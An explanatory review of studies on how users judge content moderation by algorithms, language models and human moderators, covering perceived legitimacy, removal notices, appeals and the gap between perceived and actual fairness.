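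Testing many attitudes raises the risk of a false alarm. If researchers measure five unrelated attitudes and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Gonçalves and colleagues' result for transparency is still clearly significant after correcting for this, because a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments.

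A meta-analysis, which pools many experiments into one estimate, could detect smaller gaps in trust than a single experiment can. But it would have to group employees, fellow users and customer service teams together as "human", and averaging across clear and ambiguous posts would hide the difference between the two kinds of post, which is the most plausible reason the results conflict.

### What changes with language models

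Most of these experiments took place before people had much experience with language models. In 2020, participants who read about an algorithm may have imagined a filter that looks for banned words, and the words Molina and Sundar displayed would have confirmed that impression. Unlike such a filter, a language model can write a few sentences explaining why it flagged a remark as a threat. None of these experiments showed participants a removal with an explanation that a language model had written for that particular post.

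Research on moral judgements offers a partial comparison. In *A moral Turing test*, a 2026 experiment, people read judgements by humans and language models and guessed which were which. They agreed less with judgements they believed came from AI, but showed no such bias against judgements that actually came from AI. On personal moral dilemmas, they even tended to favour the language models' judgements, until the researchers rewrote those to sound more human.

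This could mean that people like what language models write until they suspect a model wrote it, or equally that they guess "AI" when they dislike a judgement. Participants formed their own beliefs about the source, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations the way randomly assigned labels would.

Users can also agree with a machine's decisions without knowing it, so people who say they prefer human moderators may not prefer the decisions those moderators make. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026), 863 registered users of an American publisher's site judged real comments that raised concerns such as hate speech, violence or personal attacks. The users would have published about two-thirds of the comments. Their choices matched those of the site's AI system more closely than those of its professional moderators, with the largest disagreements over hate speech. The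 comparison slightly favours the AI, because it decided only whether to publish a comment before review or hold it back, while the professionals made the final decision.

Seeing automated systems make good decisions could also change people's attitudes. Martel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted AI much more after discussing a conspiracy theory with GPT-4. They also cite evidence that warning labels on misleading posts have less effect when readers think AI wrote them than when they come from ordinary people or fact-checkers. Unlike a conversation, in which people can ask questions and test the answers, a removal notice usually gives them a decision and no chance to reply.

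## How the wider process affects users' sense of fairness

Users whose posts are removed see little of the process behind the decision. They may get a notice, and sometimes a reason and a way to appeal. These can change how fair a removal seems, even when the same person or software makes the same decision.

### Perceived legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is the acceptance of an authority by the people subject to it. It matters to platforms because people are more willing to put up with unpopular decisions from an authority they consider legitimate. Pan and colleagues adapted their measure from research on public support for courts. Participants rated five statements from 1 to 5:

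- They were satisfied with how the process handled the decision.
- The process can be trusted.
- It can be fair and impartial.
- Facebook should keep using it.
- It should be the authority that makes moderation decisions.

The total runs from 5 to 25, a range of 20 points.

Pan and colleagues recruited 93 American Facebook users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw four real posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers attributed one decision each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a "digital jury" of ordinary users. They chose the outcomes at random and told participants only afterwards that the decisions were invented.

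Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. Their 1.0-point lead over contractors could be due to chance, as could the contractors' 0.8-point lead over algorithms. Stanford HAI's *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022), a policy brief on the same study, states that people also preferred experts to contractors, but the test in the paper does not support this. The study was too small to settle such comparisons. With a standard error of 0.6 points, it would usually miss a gap smaller than about 1.7, although the researchers had planned to detect one of 0.5.

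Agreement with the outcome had a much larger effect than the type of process. People who fully agreed with a decision rated the process about 7.4 points higher than people who fully disagreed, which is four times the gap between experts and algorithms. Some of this difference arises because one of the measure's five statements is about satisfaction with the decision. But that statement can account for at most four points, which leaves at least 3.4, nearly twice the largest gap between processes. The choice of posts probably matters more than this overlap. Pan and colleagues picked posts that had divided people in an earlier survey, so agreement may explain less when nearly everyone thinks a post should be removed.

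At the end, participants named the most and least trustworthy and impartial of the four processes. Some named more than one.

| | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Digital jury | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Half of the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial, but a third trusted it least, often because they thought it lacked human understanding. Of all participants, 42% said groups are more trustworthy or impartial than single moderators. A platform that already has several reviewers check a post might therefore benefit from telling users so.

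### People whose own posts were removed

Pan and colleagues' participants were onlookers, but Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators or software had removed something they posted. About 60% disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. Only 8.2% of those invited took part, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

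Reddit does not automatically tell people about a removal, and 42% of participants had not noticed theirs until the survey invitation arrived. Another 40% of all participants said they had received an explanation from the moderators. These people rated the removal as fairer and were slightly more likely to say they would post again. If the published coefficient is standardised, like those in the paper's tables, the difference in fairness ratings is about one point on a five-point scale.

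People who had received an explanation thought the removal was fairer when the explanation told them something new. Whether they thought a person or a bot had sent it made no significant difference. Jhaver and colleagues suggest this is because human moderators often paste in prepared text, so their messages read like a bot's.

The survey cannot show that explanations caused the higher ratings. Moderators who explain their removals may also run their communities better in other ways, or they may give explanations mainly when the violation is clear.

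In the paper's detailed results, people who had read the rules beforehand were less likely to consider the removal fair, although the abstract links reading the rules with seeing the removal as fair. These people may have believed that they had complied, as some said in their complaints. People who found the rules clear rated removals as fairer, and those who had spent longer on a post resented losing it more.

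### What users do after a removal

Users' ratings and stated intentions may not predict their behaviour, but researchers can observe behaviour in Reddit's public records. In their 2019 study of 32 million posts, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found that explaining why a post was removed reduced the odds of later removals, according to the abstract quoted in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, an online forum discussion. Explanations may also affect other readers. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) followed two large Reddit communities for 13 months and found that people who saw explanations addressed to others later posted more.

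The most recent of these studies, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), compares moderation notices by sender, using 11.8 million notices that Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. It scores each user from 0 to 1 on withdrawal, meaning an unusually steep drop in posting, and on resistance, meaning an unusually high rate of further removals. It defines compliance as neither withdrawing nor resisting.

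Users complied most after notices from bots. Their average compliance score was 0.045 higher than after notices from moderators' personal accounts and 0.078 higher than after notices from "modteam" accounts, which are shared and hide which moderator acted. Withdrawal was lowest after bot notices and highest after modteam notices. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a bot's notice feels less like a personal judgement, while a shared account makes an appeal seem hopeless, but they did not ask users how they felt.

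The kinds of removal involved could explain part of the difference. About 55% of the bots' notices concerned account problems, such as an account being too new, compared with 15% of those from personal accounts. A new user can comply by waiting. The bots' advantage persisted within each type of violation, which weakens this explanation. But the study did not assign notices at random, and communities that rely on bots may differ in other ways. Zhou and colleagues also identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the username, so they would have counted an automated message from a personal account as human.

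Zhou and colleagues also found that longer, more elaborate notices were associated with more resistance, especially after harmful or illegal posts. For formatting mistakes, notices that linked their points with logical connectives were associated with less resistance, perhaps because users could see what to correct. Moderators may write longer notices to people who have behaved worse, so the length itself may not have caused the resistance.

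Language models can write a long explanation for every removal at almost no cost, but the Reddit results give no reason to expect longer explanations to improve behaviour, and some reason to keep them short and specific. These results are only indirect evidence, because the study did not separate language models from the simple scripts that have long sent notices on Reddit.

Compliance is not the same as acceptance either. A user who keeps posting without another removal may still think the first one was unjust.

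### Appeals and reaching a person

Research on courts suggests that people consider a procedure fairer when they can state their case, even if they lose. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested whether this holds for automated moderation. In a large online experiment, they compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the forms of appeal improved people's sense of fairness, accountability, trustworthiness or control.

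However, as *AppealMod* (2023) points out, the cases were hypothetical and nothing participants wrote could change the unfavourable outcome. The experiment therefore tested the effect of letting people state their case when they could not win. Real platforms reverse many of the decisions users contest, and winning probably changes how people feel.

A survey of all affected users might show that appeals have little effect on perceived fairness. Suppose 1,000 people each have a post removed, 100 appeal and 40 win. If each winner's fairness rating rises by two points and nobody else's changes, the average across all 1,000 rises by only 0.08, even though the appeals restored 40 posts.

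Participants in the experiment also used their appeals to question the purpose of moderation and the use of automation, and to object to the inconsistency of the whole system. Restoring one post does not address these complaints. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier case in which Facebook suspended Lance Brown Eyes under its "real name" policy, as it did other Native Americans with similar surnames. He got his name back, but individual appeals did not change the automated checks, and the community had to turn to the press.

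Many people never appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, in which 230 had appealed and run into difficulties and 245 had not appealed. Some of those 245 did not know how to appeal, and others expected no reply.

Making it harder to appeal does not always reduce the number of successful appeals. The AppealMod system asked users for more information before a moderator read their appeal. In a four-month randomised trial in a Reddit community of over 29 million users, moderators saw only 30% of the initial appeals but granted about as many as in the comparison group. Moderators would therefore probably have rejected most of the abandoned appeals anyway. The trial did not measure whether users thought the extra step was fair.

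Users are most frustrated when they could lose an account and nobody responds. Carolina Are's *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* examines how activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQ+ users experienced the two platforms' automated appeals, and finds serious gaps in them. The Oversight Board received similar complaints in 2026 from people who described losing appeals within moments. This testimony shows what it is like to be unable to reach a person, but it comes from people with a grievance and cannot show how common the experience is.

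In workshops held in June 2020, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues asked 33 people from groups that moderation had often harmed (artists, LGBTQ+ people and people of colour) to design better moderation. Participants wanted representation in how platforms make decisions, clearer communication, including direct contact with human moderators, and more compassion. Europeans can now turn to outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose web page *New EU Digital Right* advertises "Human Review". These bodies can help only if the platform hands over the relevant material, which Meta rarely did in disputes over accounts.

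### Complaints in public

Some users whose posts are removed complain to other users. In June 2020, researchers showed 1,586 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a hateful post about immigrants or refugees and a notice that a moderator had removed it. Some participants then saw the post's author complain that the removal violated free speech, others saw the author complain of political persecution, and the rest saw no complaint.

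The free speech complaint lowered the perceived fairness of the removal by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. It had no significant effect on how legitimate or biased the moderation seemed, and the complaint about persecution had no significant effect on perceived fairness, legitimacy or bias. Most participants still approved of the removal, and the average fairness rating across all groups was 5.6. But the post was plainly hateful, and a complaint might sway more people when the removal is debatable.

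The experiment measured opinions, not whether anyone shared the complaint or left the site. But it shows that people can come to see a removal as less fair even when the post, the rule and the decision stay the same.

### Perceived and actual fairness

A removal is actually fair, as the term is used here, if the post broke the rules and the platform would have treated the same post the same way whoever wrote it. Users' ratings do not show whether either condition was met. Jhaver and colleagues say they could not check whether the removals in their survey were legitimate, so the 60% who called theirs unfair may include people the moderators wronged and people who had plainly broken a rule.

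If a platform judges its notices by average ratings alone, it may choose the wrong one. In this invented example, 10% of removals are wrongful and users rate fairness from 1 to 5:

| Notice | Rating of correct removals | Rating of wrongful removals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.95 |
| Informative explanation | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.64 |
| Merely persuasive explanation | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.75 |

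The persuasive notice gets the highest average fairness rating because it leads users to accept wrongful removals. The informative notice is better for users because it helps those with a good case recognise it and appeal. To tell the two kinds of notice apart, a platform would need to have experts judge the removals independently, then compare users' ratings of correct and wrongful removals.

The danger is realistic with language models, which can give fluent reasons for a wrong decision. In the German experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, bad advice misled far more people when it came as a single suggestion with a short reason than when it gave arguments for and against several options. The participants were reporting other people's posts, but removal notices also usually give users one conclusion and one reason.

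Distrust of a correct decision is hard to avoid when users dislike the rule. If a post divides users evenly, a platform that applies its policy perfectly will still disappoint about half of them. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that those users will also think less of the process.

Checking whether moderation is actually fair requires examining the posts themselves. In *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), a researcher compared 48 removed posts and comments from throwaway accounts, which people create for temporary use, with the rules of Reddit and of each community. Two assistants confirmed the judgements. All of the removals appeared justified, although with only 48 cases the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. The check also didn't show whether moderators left up the same violations by users they recognised, which would be unfair even if every removal from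 a throwaway account was justified.
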